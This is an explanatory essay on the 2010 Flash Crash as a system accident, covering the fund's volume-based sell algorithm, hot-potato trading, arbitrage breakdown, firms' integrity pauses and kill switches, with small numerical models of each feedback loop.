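# The 2010 Flash Crash as a System Accident

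## What happened on 6 May 2010, and what a system accident is

The Flash Crash was a sudden fall in United States share and index-futures prices on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Prices dropped by 5 to 6 percent within minutes, on top of losses from earlier in the day, and recovered almost as fast. The crash began in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It then spread to individual shares and to exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of assets and have shares that trade like a company's. Regulators, economists and prosecutors have disagreed ever since about whether anyone in particular caused it. The crash may have had no single culprit and resulted instead from interactions among trading programs that each followed a reasonable rule.

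Two booksellers on Amazon showed how that can happen, on a much smaller scale, in April 2011. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a member of his laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies started at $1,730,045.91, and the next day both cost nearly $2.8 million. Eisen watched the page and worked out the sellers' rules. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

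Each rule makes commercial sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and would have had to buy a copy elsewhere to fill an order, so it needed a margin. But one full round multiplies bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, and *n* rounds multiply it by 1.268 to the power *n*. Because that factor is above 1, the price grows without limit. A copy that starts at $100 passes $23 million after 52 rounds. The real price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 shipping. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23 because, Eisen supposes, somebody had noticed.

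Neither program contained the number 1.268, which drove the price up. But a price ceiling in either one would have stopped the climb, and Eisen remarks that both lacked a "built-in sanity check". So even in this small case, one could reasonably blame either the loop or the sellers.

### The afternoon in outline

The standard reconstruction of the crash is the official report of 30 September 2010, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Its authors were staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, an economic study of trading in the E-mini, reprint much of its chronology. In US Eastern time, the afternoon went like this:

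- **Before 2:32 p.m.** Worry about European government debt weighs on prices, and the cost of insuring against a Greek default rises. At 2:00 the S&P 500 is 1.78 percent down on the day, according to slides that SEC and CFTC (2010) staff prepared later that month.
- **2:32.** A mutual-fund group ("the fund") starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already holds. It hands the job to a program, the sell algorithm, which sets its pace by the market's trading volume.
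- **From about 2:41.** The fall steepens. The index was 4.35 percent down at 2:40; between 2:45 and 2:47 it is 8.58 percent down.
- **2:45:28.** An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, stops trading in the contract for five seconds. The sell algorithm has by now sold about 35,000 contracts. Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1 percent of the level at the start of the day.
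- **2:45:33.** Trading resumes. The E-mini steadies and then climbs, while many individual shares and exchange-traded funds go on falling.
- **By 3:08.** The E-mini is back near its level before the drop, and most shares have recovered too.

The damage was very uneven. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 300 securities traded at prices 60 percent or more away from their 2:40 prices, in over 20,000 trades that the exchanges later cancelled. Yet CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) found that about 86 percent of securities never fell as much as 10 percent below their 2:40 prices. Some of the rest traded at one cent. Exchange-traded funds made up about 70 percent of the US-listed securities that fell by 60 percent or more.

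People often explain such an event by saying that somebody typed the wrong number into an order, which traders call a "fat finger" error. The staffs found no evidence of a fat finger error, hacking or terrorism, though in May 2010 they could not completely rule these out.

### How the market worked

Prices in a market like the E-mini come from an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell, each with a quantity and a price. A trader who posts a *limit order* sets the worst price they will accept, and the order waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A trader who sends a *market order* accepts the best prices available from the waiting orders. The exchange's computer fills the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or a little over $50,000 in May 2010. Prices move in ticks of a quarter of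 an index point, so one tick changes the value of a contract by $12.50. Everyone can see the quantities of buy and sell orders waiting within ten ticks of the last price, but not who placed them.

Liquidity is the ease with which a trader can buy or sell a large amount without moving the price much. The usual measure is order-book depth, the quantity waiting near the current price. Suppose buyers are waiting for 200 contracts at 1,120.00 and another 200 at each tick below. A market order to sell 300 contracts fills the first 200 at 1,120.00 and the other 100 one tick lower. If only 20 contracts are waiting at each level, the same order uses up 15 levels, and the last contract sells at 1,116.50, fourteen ticks below the first. The price falls further only because buyers have fewer contracts waiting in the book, and they can cancel those orders at any moment.

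Falling prices can also trigger more selling. Many investors leave *stop-loss orders*, instructions to sell at any price once the market touches a set level. These orders limit an investor's loss, but many of them at nearby levels can trigger one another. The CME's safeguard against this pauses trading in the E-mini when the next batch of stop orders would move the price more than six index points. During the pause traders may enter, change or cancel orders, and the market reopens with an auction. The safeguard had already halted the E-mini several times during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008.

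More than 15,000 accounts traded the June E-mini contract between 3 and 6 May. The accounts have no official labels, so Kirilenko and colleagues sorted them by how they traded. They looked first for intermediaries, which buy and sell all day and hold very little. To qualify, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash. Its position at the close had to average no more than 5 percent of its daily volume, and its holdings during the day could typically differ from that closing position by no more than 0.5 percent of volume.

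| Type of trader | How Kirilenko and colleagues defined it | Who it probably was |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The 16 intermediaries with the most trades | Firms whose programs act within milliseconds |
| Market makers | All other intermediaries, about 189 active on a normal day | Firms doing similar business much less often |
| Fundamental buyers and sellers | Ten or more contracts a day, with a closing position of at least 15 percent of the day's volume | Institutions with longer horizons, the fund among them |
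| Small traders | Fewer than ten contracts a day | Private individuals |
| Opportunistic traders | Everyone else | Arbitrageurs and others who move in and out with larger positions |

The high-frequency traders, about 15 accounts on an average day, took part in 34 percent of trading volume over the three days before the crash, and market makers accounted for a further 10 percent. On 6 May these shares fell to 29 and 9 percent. In normal conditions such firms buy from a seller who arrives now and sell to a buyer who arrives a minute later. But no rule in the E-mini market requires them to do this, and they hold only small amounts while they do it. Over the four days the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500, so other buyers had to take most of the 75,000 contracts the fund wanted to sell.

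Arbitrageurs absorbed much of the E-mini selling and passed it on to the stock market. Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it, or its equivalent, where it is more expensive. When an E-mini contract expires, the exchange settles it in cash against the S&P 500 itself, so the future and the shares in the index should cost nearly the same. Suppose the E-mini falls to 1,110 while the shares still trade at prices that put the index at 1,115. A trader who buys one contract and sells about $55,000 worth of the shares locks in five points, or $250 before costs, whichever way the market goes next. Such trades push the future up and the shares down until the gap closes, and programs look for these gaps continuously. On 6 May, the arbitrageurs bought E-mini contracts and sold either the shares or SPY, a large exchange-traded fund that tracks the index. This spread the shortage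 of buyers from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York.

### System accidents and component failures

The American sociologist Charles Perrow studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* he set out a theory of how ordinary parts can combine into a disaster. A system accident, which he also called a normal accident, happens when two or more failures, perhaps quite small ones, interact in a way that no designer or operator foresaw. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains that such an accident may be very rare, and is normal only because the system's structure makes it inescapable.

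Perrow held that two properties together expose a system to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, in which parts affect each other in sequences that nobody planned and that people find hard to see or understand at the time. The essay *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes the book as saying that a component can interact with others "outside the normal production sequence". Feedback loops, parts that serve several purposes and instruments that measure indirectly all add to this complexity. The second property is tight coupling, in which one part's output feeds the next so quickly and rigidly that there is "no slack or buffer or give" between them, and nobody has time to step in.

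Three Mile Island shows both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the accident in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve correctly opened to reduce it but then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the valve's electric power went off, and the operators wrongly concluded that the valve had closed. They did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam.

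They also had no gauge for the water covering the reactor core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. They judged it by the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, which was high. They feared the emergency pumps would fill the tank completely, so they cut back the emergency water. The core overheated, and over half of it melted.

Cutting the water turned a leak into a meltdown, and it was what their training had taught them to do. Even for an accident at a single plant, the number of causes depends on who is counting. *Accidents, Normal* counts four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the staff could have dealt easily with any of the four on its own. *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), which the NRC's staff drew up a week after the accident, lists six "potential human, design and mechanical failures", including that valves had shut off both backup supplies of feedwater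 before the trouble began.

In a component failure accident, by contrast, one part breaks and the consequences follow a path that people can understand. A dam is the kind of example Perrow uses. It is tightly coupled, since nothing can hold back the water once the wall fails, but its parts do not interact in surprising ways. A university is the opposite. It has many unplanned interactions but also plenty of slack, so if a teacher falls ill, a colleague can take the class. The Amazon loop was somewhat complex but loosely coupled. Each round took a day, and a person could have stepped in at any point, whereas on 6 May a comparable round took seconds or less.

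In the purest system accident, no one did anything seriously wrong, so even a very large disaster may not qualify. *Accidents, Normal* excludes the Challenger shuttle, Chernobyl and the chemical leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands, on the grounds that designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. The entry suggests that system accidents may now also occur in global financial markets, though safety researchers dispute parts of the theory.

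### The rival answers

That last condition makes the argument over the Flash Crash more than a quarrel about words. Calling it a system accident would excuse any firm or person whose bad behavior was necessary for the crash, but if there was no such behavior, a search for a culprit will produce a scapegoat.

The day after the official report came out, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in a statement, *Crash Cart* (2010), that "there was no one culprit". The trade journalist Rob Daly concluded from the same report, in *The Telltale Trade*, that regulators had traced the day's events to one sale by the asset manager Waddell & Reed. Critics of high-frequency trading blamed the fast firms, which they said competed with Waddell & Reed to sell when the market needed buyers. In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, of helping to bring prices down with large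 sell orders that he never intended to execute.

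## How the fund's sell algorithm and fast traders reacted to each other

The argument that nobody in particular caused the crash depends heavily on one feedback loop. The fund's program sold more contracts when trading was heavy, and the high-frequency firms that bought from it made trading heavier by reselling quickly, which prompted the program to sell even faster. The economist Donald Marron described this loop on his blog the day after the official report, in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). Most of the later argument is about how strong the loop was and whether it could have pushed prices down as far as they fell.

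### Two sensible rules

The sell algorithm aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute. If the market traded 20,000 contracts between 2:33 and 2:34, the algorithm tried to sell 1,800 between 2:34 and 2:35. Large investors use rules like this to avoid swamping the market. The program slows down when trading is quiet and speeds up when many others are trading. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), defended the sale by pointing out that the program sent its orders in relatively small quantities and that nobody else in the market knew how many contracts the fund meant to sell in total.

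The sell algorithm used trading volume to estimate how much the market could absorb. That works on an ordinary day, but volume measures how many contracts have just changed hands, not how many people are still willing to buy. On 6 May, volume rose while the supply of willing buyers collapsed. The CFTC and SEC warned that heavy volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity when prices are volatile.

The algorithm also took no account of price or time, so it would sell however far the price had fallen and finish as soon as volume allowed. The trade magazine Financial Planning reported that such programs could take account of time, price and volume, but that the trader had picked a volume-only one from a pull-down menu. Andrei Kirilenko, then a senior economist at the CFTC, told the magazine it was "an unfortunate selection when markets were already under stress".

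Either of the missing limits would have weakened the loop. A minimum duration of two hours would have held the average to 625 contracts a minute, however heavy the trading. A price floor would have stopped the program partway through the price decline. The fund had earlier sold a similar amount much more slowly, so the speed was a choice. But the official account of the program may be too simple. Three weeks after the official report, Flood wrote in *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* that the algorithm may have responded more to price changes than the regulators said. If so, it would have been less likely to keep selling into a falling market.

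The fast traders' rule was to hold small positions for short periods. Their combined limit was about 4,000 contracts, worth some $220 million that afternoon. At that limit, each tick down would have cost them $50,000, and a 5 percent fall about $11 million. Estimates by Kirilenko and colleagues imply that, when prices were steady, these firms shed about half a percent of their holdings every second. At that rate a position halves in a little over two minutes, so a firm that bought from the fund at 2:35 would have resold much of its purchase before 2:40.

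If a pension fund or an arbitrageur bought the contract, they held it for a while, but another fast trader with the same rule soon put it up for sale again. Traders call this hot-potato trading because each holder quickly passes the contract on to avoid a loss. Each sale adds to the market's volume, even though the group as a whole holds no more contracts than before. The sell algorithm did not distinguish this volume from purchases by investors who intended to keep what they bought.

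### A model of the loop

A small model shows how the two rules combine. It is an illustration with round numbers, not a reconstruction of 6 May. Let *s* be the number of contracts the algorithm sells in one minute, and let *B* be the volume that has nothing to do with those sales. Suppose each contract it sells sets off *k* further trades within the minute as fast traders pass it around. Total volume is then *B* + (1 + *k*)*s*, and if the algorithm sells a fraction *p* of that volume in the next minute, its next sales are

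*s′* = *p*(*B* + (1 + *k*)*s*), with *p* = 0.09.

Each contract sold in one minute therefore adds *p*(1 + *k*) contracts to the sales of the next. Take *k* = 5. A hundred contracts sold by the fund become 600 contracts of volume, and the algorithm responds by selling 54 more. Those 54 lead to another 29 a minute later, then 16, and the echoes die away. They die away as long as *p*(1 + *k*) is below 1, in which case sales settle at a steady rate of

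*s\** = *pB* / (1 − *p*(1 + *k*)).

The table assumes that *B* is 20,000 contracts a minute and that the algorithm starts from nothing.

| Further trades per contract sold (*k*) | Added sales next minute per contract sold | Steady rate of sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | about 1,980 | about 38 minutes |
| 5 | 0.54 | about 3,910 | just over 20 minutes |
| 9 | 0.90 | 18,000 | just over 10 minutes |
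| 11 | 1.08 | none: sales grow every minute | just under 8 minutes |

Above a *k* of about 10.1, no steady rate exists because the multiplier is greater than 1. The booksellers' prices on Amazon had no ceiling for the same reason. This threshold has a limited effect in practice because the fund had a fixed number of contracts to sell. The order runs out after eight minutes above the threshold and after ten below it. A sharper change occurs below the threshold, where going from five further trades per contract to nine multiplies the steady rate by more than four. A person watching the market would see only that it had become busier.

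The model describes how fast the fund sells but does not include prices. The effect on the price depends on how quickly buyers replace the orders the fund's sales fill. The market would easily absorb two thousand contracts a minute if buyers kept refilling the order book, but without new orders that rate could be ruinous.

### How well the loop fits the record

The best evidence for hot-potato trading comes from the 14 seconds just before the exchange's five-second halt. The CFTC and SEC reported that high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in that time but increased their net holdings by only about 200. They traded over 1,900 contracts a second, compared with an average of about 99 for the entire market on the three previous days. Because the algorithm was set to sell nine percent of the previous minute's volume, 27,000 contracts of trading would have led it to sell another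 2,430 over the following minute. At the time of the burst, the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts.

Albert Kyle, one of Kirilenko's co-authors, concluded in his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the surge in volume "amplified the speed" of the fund's sale and probably increased its temporary effect on the price. Themis Trading, a brokerage that has long criticized high-frequency trading, accepted this mechanism but blamed the fast traders. It considered the order harmless and said their frenetic pace made the algorithm finish in 20 minutes. Themis likened the trading to circular trading, in which a closely knit group of brokers buy and sell among themselves to move a price. But the loop can arise without any agreement among the firms, as each tries to get rid of its own contracts.

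By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen and a half minutes, or 2,600 a minute. In the model, with *B* at 20,000 and no feedback, it would have sold about 26,000 in that time, so the loop would account for roughly a quarter of the total. But if *B* was 25,000, it would have sold about 33,000 even without hot-potato trading. Nobody has measured *B* or *k* separately, and the loop's share cannot be worked out from total volume, because falling prices, stop-loss orders and arbitrage also produced trades.

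The fund's algorithm cannot have accounted for 9 percent of trading between 2:41 and 2:44. According to the official report, fast traders traded 140,000 contracts in those minutes, over 33 percent of all trading. Themis calculated from this that the whole market had traded about 424,000 contracts. Nine percent of that is about 38,000, which is more than the fund sold during the entire fall. CME Group put the fund's share of sales at under 5 percent in the last three and a half minutes before the low.

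The delay built into the rule may explain some of this. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9 percent of the last minute's volume is only 4.5 percent of the current minute's, so the program would fall behind even while following its instructions exactly. It may also have failed to fill its quota, or someone may have held it back. Whichever it was, the loop was much weaker than it would have been at 9 percent. With *k* at 9, cutting *p* from 0.09 to 0.05 reduces the steady rate in the model from 18,000 contracts a minute to 2,000.

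CME Group also objected that the fund sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rallying. More than half did remain after the halt, about 40,000, and the algorithm sold them in six or seven minutes, at around 6,000 a minute. That was more than twice as fast as it had sold while the market was falling. The volume rule would produce this if trading stayed heavy, so the faster selling supports the loop as an account of the fund's speed. It also weakens any explanation in which that speed alone drove the price, since the return of buyers raised prices even while the fund was selling faster than ever.

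CME Group, the exchange company whose own market was under scrutiny, made a last objection that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million traded that day. This is its weakest objection, because hot-potato trading inflated the day's total and the fund's sales all went in one direction within twenty minutes. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, by Kyle and Anna Obizhaeva, compares the 2010 sale with the crashes of 1929 and 1987 and two other episodes. It measures each sale against the pace of its own market rather than by the clock, and finds that imbalances that look small were extreme outliers. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin reached a compatible view. In a passage quoted in WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash*, they hold that the unsettled market, together with the size and execution of the fund's trades, is enough to explain the crash.

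### Who bought the contracts

The number of contracts the intermediaries were prepared to hold is a better yardstick than the day's volume, and the most careful evidence on it comes from Kirilenko and colleagues' 2017 study. They used the exchange's audit trail, which records the time, to the nearest second, and the accounts on both sides of every completed trade in the June contract from 3 to 6 May. They sorted the intermediaries by their trading on the first three days only, so a firm that abandoned its usual habits on 6 May stayed in its group. This let them compare the crash with normal trading by the same 16 high-frequency accounts. The official report's description of E-mini trading relied partly on an early version of this analysis, so the two are not independent.

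The high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. During the fall, the long-term sellers in the data sold 33,944 more contracts than the long-term buyers bought. That gap is close to the 35,000 contracts the fund had sold, so the other long-term investors must have bought about as many as they sold. Even if the high-frequency traders and market makers held their maximum of 6,000, about 28,000 contracts had to go to somebody else. Most of these went to the opportunistic traders, the group that includes the arbitrageurs. In his slides, Kyle concluded that the fast traders' holdings were too small either to have caused the crash or to have prevented it.

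These numbers suggest an explanation that hardly needs the volume loop. The study draws on a theoretical model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang, in which staying in the market all day costs money, so intermediaries keep only enough capacity for the usual imbalances. When a sudden wave of sell orders exceeds that capacity, they buy more only after the price has fallen enough to compensate them for the risk. Prices can then crash without any bad news. In this model, a program selling at a constant 2,600 contracts a minute could also have caused trouble, and the loop would have made the crash faster or deeper without being its root cause.

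To see whether the intermediaries changed their behavior, Kirilenko and colleagues also estimated how each group's holdings moved with the price in every second of trading. In normal trading, when the price fell by one tick, high-frequency traders as a group sold about 31 contracts in the same second, while market makers bought about 15. During the crash, high-frequency traders sold about 33, which was statistically indistinguishable from before, but market makers bought only about one. A second later the market makers were selling, and they began to buy only after several more seconds. They still bought as prices fell, but late, and they kept most of what they had bought until after the halt.

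So the fast traders carried on as usual, at least while prices were falling. After the halt, they began to sell when the price rose, whereas before they had bought. The estimate for the price decline is rough because it rests on less than 14 minutes of trading. Its margin of error is about 14 contracts per tick in either direction, so it could have missed a moderate change. Earlier versions of the paper had drawn harsher conclusions about these firms.

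The high-frequency traders could do harm during the crash without changing how they traded. They normally sold as prices fell, slightly ahead of others. On 3 to 5 May, they accounted for 34 percent of all contracts sold directly to waiting buyers, but 55 percent of the last 100 before the best buying price dropped and only 15 percent of the first 100 at the new price. They tended to take the last buy orders at one price and leave the selling at the next price to others. Kirilenko and colleagues read this as evidence of "quote sniping", in which a fast firm trades against orders that slower traders have not yet had time to update. On a calm day, new orders quickly replace the ones that fast firms take, but when the order book is emptying, the same habit removes buy orders while few new ones are arriving.

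The fast traders bought contracts in the first minutes of the fund's sale, which slowed the fall in prices. Shortly before the halt, they began competing with the fund to sell. They sold about 2,000 of those contracts aggressively, accepting the prices buyers were offering instead of waiting for better ones, and prices dropped sharply at the same time. Two thousand contracts would be a trivial amount in a normal E-mini market, but it was nearly twice the quantity of buy orders left when trading stopped.

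None of this proves who moved the price. A firm that sells as the price falls may be pushing it down, reacting to the fall, or both, and the study explicitly makes no causal claim. Its data also include only completed trades, not orders that firms posted and then withdrew, so they cannot show whose cancellations emptied the order book.

### How the algorithm placed its orders

Nanex, a market data company, disputed that the fund's trades started the loop. In Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash*, it said the trades did not occur near the "ignition point" of the crash. Its chief executive, Eric Hunsader, called the fund's algorithm a red herring in Euromoney's *Securities trading*. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Nanex also argued that the fund only posted offers to sell and waited for buyers, and never sent marketable orders, which trade immediately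 against orders already waiting.

A program's effect on the price depends on whether it sells to waiting buyers or posts its own sell orders. Suppose the highest bid is 1,120.00 and the lowest asking price is 1,120.25. A program that sells at 1,120.00 uses up a buy order, and when the orders at that level run out, the price drops. A program that posts its contracts at 1,120.25 doesn't lower the price directly, because it leaves the buy orders in place, but it can still hold the price down by selling to buyers who might otherwise have paid more.

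But the volume loop would run in either case. A fast trader who buys the fund's contract at 1,120.25 has as much reason to resell it as one who buys at 1,120.00, and each resale still adds to the volume that sets the algorithm's next target. So even if Nanex were right about the orders, its objection would apply only to the fund's direct effect on the price.

Nanex was probably wrong to say that the fund never used orders that trade at once. The finance scholars Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen studied the sell program's trading and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade at once, and half were limit orders. Some of the limit orders may also have traded at once, if their prices were low enough.

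Nanex has a better case on timing. Themis Trading quotes the conclusion of what appears to be an early draft of Menkveld and Yueshen's paper, which used data supplied by the fund. The conclusion reports that the fund's trading did not directly cause any of the steep price drops before the halt, but that strong net selling by others and a sharp fall in the price followed its trades by about 300 milliseconds. This looks like a chain reaction in which the fund's sales drove the price down by prompting faster firms to sell. The sequence alone does not prove this, because an algorithm that follows volume sells most when everybody is trading heavily, and in a falling market the others might have sold at those moments anyway.

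### When arbitrage failed

In their published paper, *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) instead emphasize the link between the E-mini and the stock market. They argue that arbitrage between the two broke down on 6 May, leaving the fund with only the buyers in the E-mini market. They describe their evidence as suggestive and note that such a breakdown can be extremely costly for the seller. On this account, the fund was among the losers from the crash.

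Their explanation fits the intermediaries' limits well, since the contracts those firms could not hold left the futures market mainly through arbitrageurs. It also fits the loop, because in the model a contract that an arbitrageur buys and keeps sets off no further trades. If the arbitrageurs withdraw, the contract passes through more hands before someone keeps it, and *k* rises. The missing arbitrage may therefore have caused some of the hot-potato trading. *HFTs and Flash Events*, another study of sudden price moves, interprets Menkveld and Yueshen as saying that the mutual fund alone cannot explain the crash, which grew out of the interaction between market participants.

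The breakdown cannot have lasted for the whole fall, because opportunistic traders took most of the excess contracts. But a little over two minutes would have been long enough for the fund, selling at its average pace of 2,600 contracts a minute, to fill the intermediaries' entire capacity, even if the intermediaries had started with no contracts.

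## How safety pauses at individual firms drained the market

The intermediaries could take only a few thousand contracts from the fund, and only while they stayed in the market. On 6 May many trading firms reduced or withdrew their orders, often because they had set up their systems to do so. An integrity pause is an automatic halt in one firm's trading when its data look wrong or prices move beyond its limits. The pause protects the firm from buying at a false price or into a collapse. It also removes the firm's buy orders from the book, so the next seller gets a lower price, which may trigger a pause at another firm.

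This second loop can run without any rise in trading volume, and it fits the stock market better than the E-mini. High-frequency traders in the E-mini kept trading much as usual while prices fell, whereas some shares and exchange-traded funds ran out of serious buyers.

### Two copies of the same price

High-frequency firms that trade shares usually receive prices by two routes. Each exchange sells a direct feed of its own data, and a slower public feed combines the data from all the exchanges. Firms trade on the direct feeds. *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's observation that firms keep the public feed as a check. If the feeds disagree, the firm may be sending orders based on wrong prices.

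On 6 May the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) fell behind in publishing its data. Its direct feeds ran an average of about 0.008 seconds late, but for some shares the data it sent to the public feed arrived more than 20 seconds late on average. A $40 share falling by 1 percent a minute loses about 13 cents in 20 seconds, so with that delay the public feed would show a price about 13 cents above the direct one. On a calm day the same delay might produce no difference. Firms that compared the two feeds as a check were therefore most likely to find a mismatch where prices were falling fastest, and they could not easily know which feed was wrong. The official report called the resulting halts "feed-driven integrity pauses".

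Firms had other reasons to stop trading. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report, which lists worries about unintended positions and about whether systems could handle so many orders. An unintended position can arise when an exchange cancels one of two matching trades. For example, a firm might buy an exchange-traded fund at a very low price and sell the shares it contains. If the exchange later cancels the purchase, the firm owns nothing to offset the sale. Some firms also said they feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, because prices were falling across so many kinds of securities. Some of them widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, others withdrew part of their orders, and some stopped bidding. A few went back to trading by hand but could follow only a handful of securities.

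Once these firms had gone, some of the remaining buy orders were stub quotes, which are priced so far from the market that nobody expects them to trade. Market makers could use them to meet their duty to quote prices. Where the only bid left was a stub quote at one cent, a market order sold the share for one cent. Gharib (2020), in *Designing a Socio-Technical Business Process for Analyzing Information Quality Requirements*, considers that these quotes contributed significantly to the severity of the crash.

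How much the late data mattered is in dispute. The official report denied that pauses caused by late data played "a dominant role", a judgment that Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin have challenged. Building on their work, MacKenzie suggests that failed data checks might have shut down much of automated share trading and led to the disorder that followed. His position is closer to the report's than it sounds, since a cause can matter a great deal without being dominant.

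The direct feeds were nearly on time, which supports the official report because firms had accurate prices to trade on. But a check that compares two feeds fails when either one is late, so accurate direct feeds would not have prevented the pauses. Data checks and price limits would also have stopped firms in the same few minutes, which makes it hard to tell which caused the pauses. Researchers could try to separate the two by comparing shares whose public data lagged badly with similar shares whose data arrived on time, to see which lost their buy orders first. Late share data from New York seems unlikely to have started the fall in futures prices in Chicago, but it may have made the fall worse, because an arbitrageur who distrusts the share prices cannot safely buy E-mini contracts against them.

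### Five firms and a falling price

Firms also paused when their data were good. According to the official report, the rapid fall in prices set off internal risk controls, and firms cut back, paused or completely stopped trading.

Five firms each bid for 200 contracts, so the order book starts with a depth of 1,000. The first firm leaves once the price has fallen by 1 percent, the second at 2 percent, and so on up to the fifth, which stays until the fall reaches 5 percent. Let *Q* be the number of contracts that other traders want to sell, and suppose that

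fall in percent = *Q* / remaining depth.

If *Q* is 900, the price falls by 0.9 percent and no firm leaves. If *Q* is 1,600, the price first falls by 1.6 percent and one firm leaves. Depth drops to 800, so the fall grows to 2 percent and the second firm leaves. With a depth of 600, the fall reaches 2.67 percent, which is within the third firm's limit, so no more firms leave. If *Q* is 2,000, the price first falls by 2 percent and two firms leave at once. The fall then grows to 3.33 percent and the third firm leaves, and when it reaches 5 percent, the last two leave.

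| Contracts for sale (*Q*) | Fall while all five firms bid | Firms that leave | Final fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.9 percent | none | 0.9 percent |
| 1,600 | 1.6 percent | two | 2.67 percent |
| 1,799 | 1.8 percent | two | just under 3 percent |
| 1,800 | 1.8 percent | all five | no buyers left |
| 2,000 | 2 percent | all five | no buyers left |

Three firms are still bidding after 1,799 contracts have been sold, but one more sale makes the third firm stop bidding, and the other two then stop as well. Without any limits, selling the same 1,800 contracts would have lowered the price by only 1.8 percent. An investigator looking for the order that caused this collapse could therefore blame someone who sold a single contract.

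The firms' limits average 3 percent. If all five had left at 3 percent, the market would have withstood any sale below 3,000 contracts, because no cautious firm would have left early and pushed the price toward the others' limits. But there would also have been no warning, since the depth would have stayed at 1,000 until it dropped to zero. The example leaves out buyers who return or who are drawn in by the lower price, and the recovery on 6 May depended on them.

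Pauses reduce the depth of the market, while stop-loss orders add to the selling. If *Q* is 1,700 and two firms leave, the fall stops at 2.83 percent. If one investor also has a stop-loss order to sell 100 contracts once the price is down 2.5 percent, *Q* rises to 1,800 and the order book empties. Trading firms use stop-loss orders too. Min and Borch point out that these orders stay hidden until the market reaches their price, so other firms cannot allow for them.

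The E-mini came close to this kind of cascade. When the CME's safeguard stopped trading, enough stop orders were waiting just below the market price to push it down more than half a percent further.

### A careful firm and a severed cable

Min and Borch conclude from the pauses that practices that make each firm more reliable can, under some conditions, make the whole market less stable, which they present as a paradox. They take their idea of reliability from research on organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. Such organizations look for small failures and act on them early, which for a trading firm can mean leaving the market.

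Min, Borch and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions between September 2017 and December 2020 to find out how trading firms handle such risks. Min and Borch looked most closely at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that uses a machine-learning system to trade futures, mainly on the CME. They interviewed 18 people there, some several times, made three visits of a couple of days each and read 324 pages of internal documents.

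In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut two transatlantic cables that Tyler Capital used to monitor its trading system. The network company had placed the cables far apart so that one could replace the other. The trading system ran on a server in the CME's data center near Chicago and could have gone on trading, but the staff in London could no longer watch its orders at full speed. They tried a manual monitoring tool that the CME provided, and the head of trading decided that it was not good enough. Almost 30 minutes after the first alert, he activated the kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders. The network came back about twelve hours later, and the staff then checked the whole system and reconciled every order.

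Firms routinely use a kill switch when they are losing too much money. Tyler Capital used it because it could no longer monitor its trading, although the trading itself was working properly. One medium-sized firm withdrawing on an ordinary day is unlikely to harm anybody. But if many firms relied on the same two cables and were equally careful, a ship's anchor that damaged the cables could remove a large share of the buyers in Chicago within half an hour. The NYSE's late data on 6 May similarly affected many firms at once, and programs reacted to it much faster than the staff in London could.

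The fieldwork supports the claim that firms withdraw out of caution better than the claim that such withdrawals damaged the market on 6 May. Min and Borch document one cautious firm, Tyler Capital, but think it has probably gone further in this direction than most of its competitors. The firm also agreed to be named, perhaps because it hoped to set a standard for the industry, and the researchers checked what people told them against documents and their own observations. But they began their interviews seven years after the crash, and they rely on the official report and on MacKenzie for the second claim.

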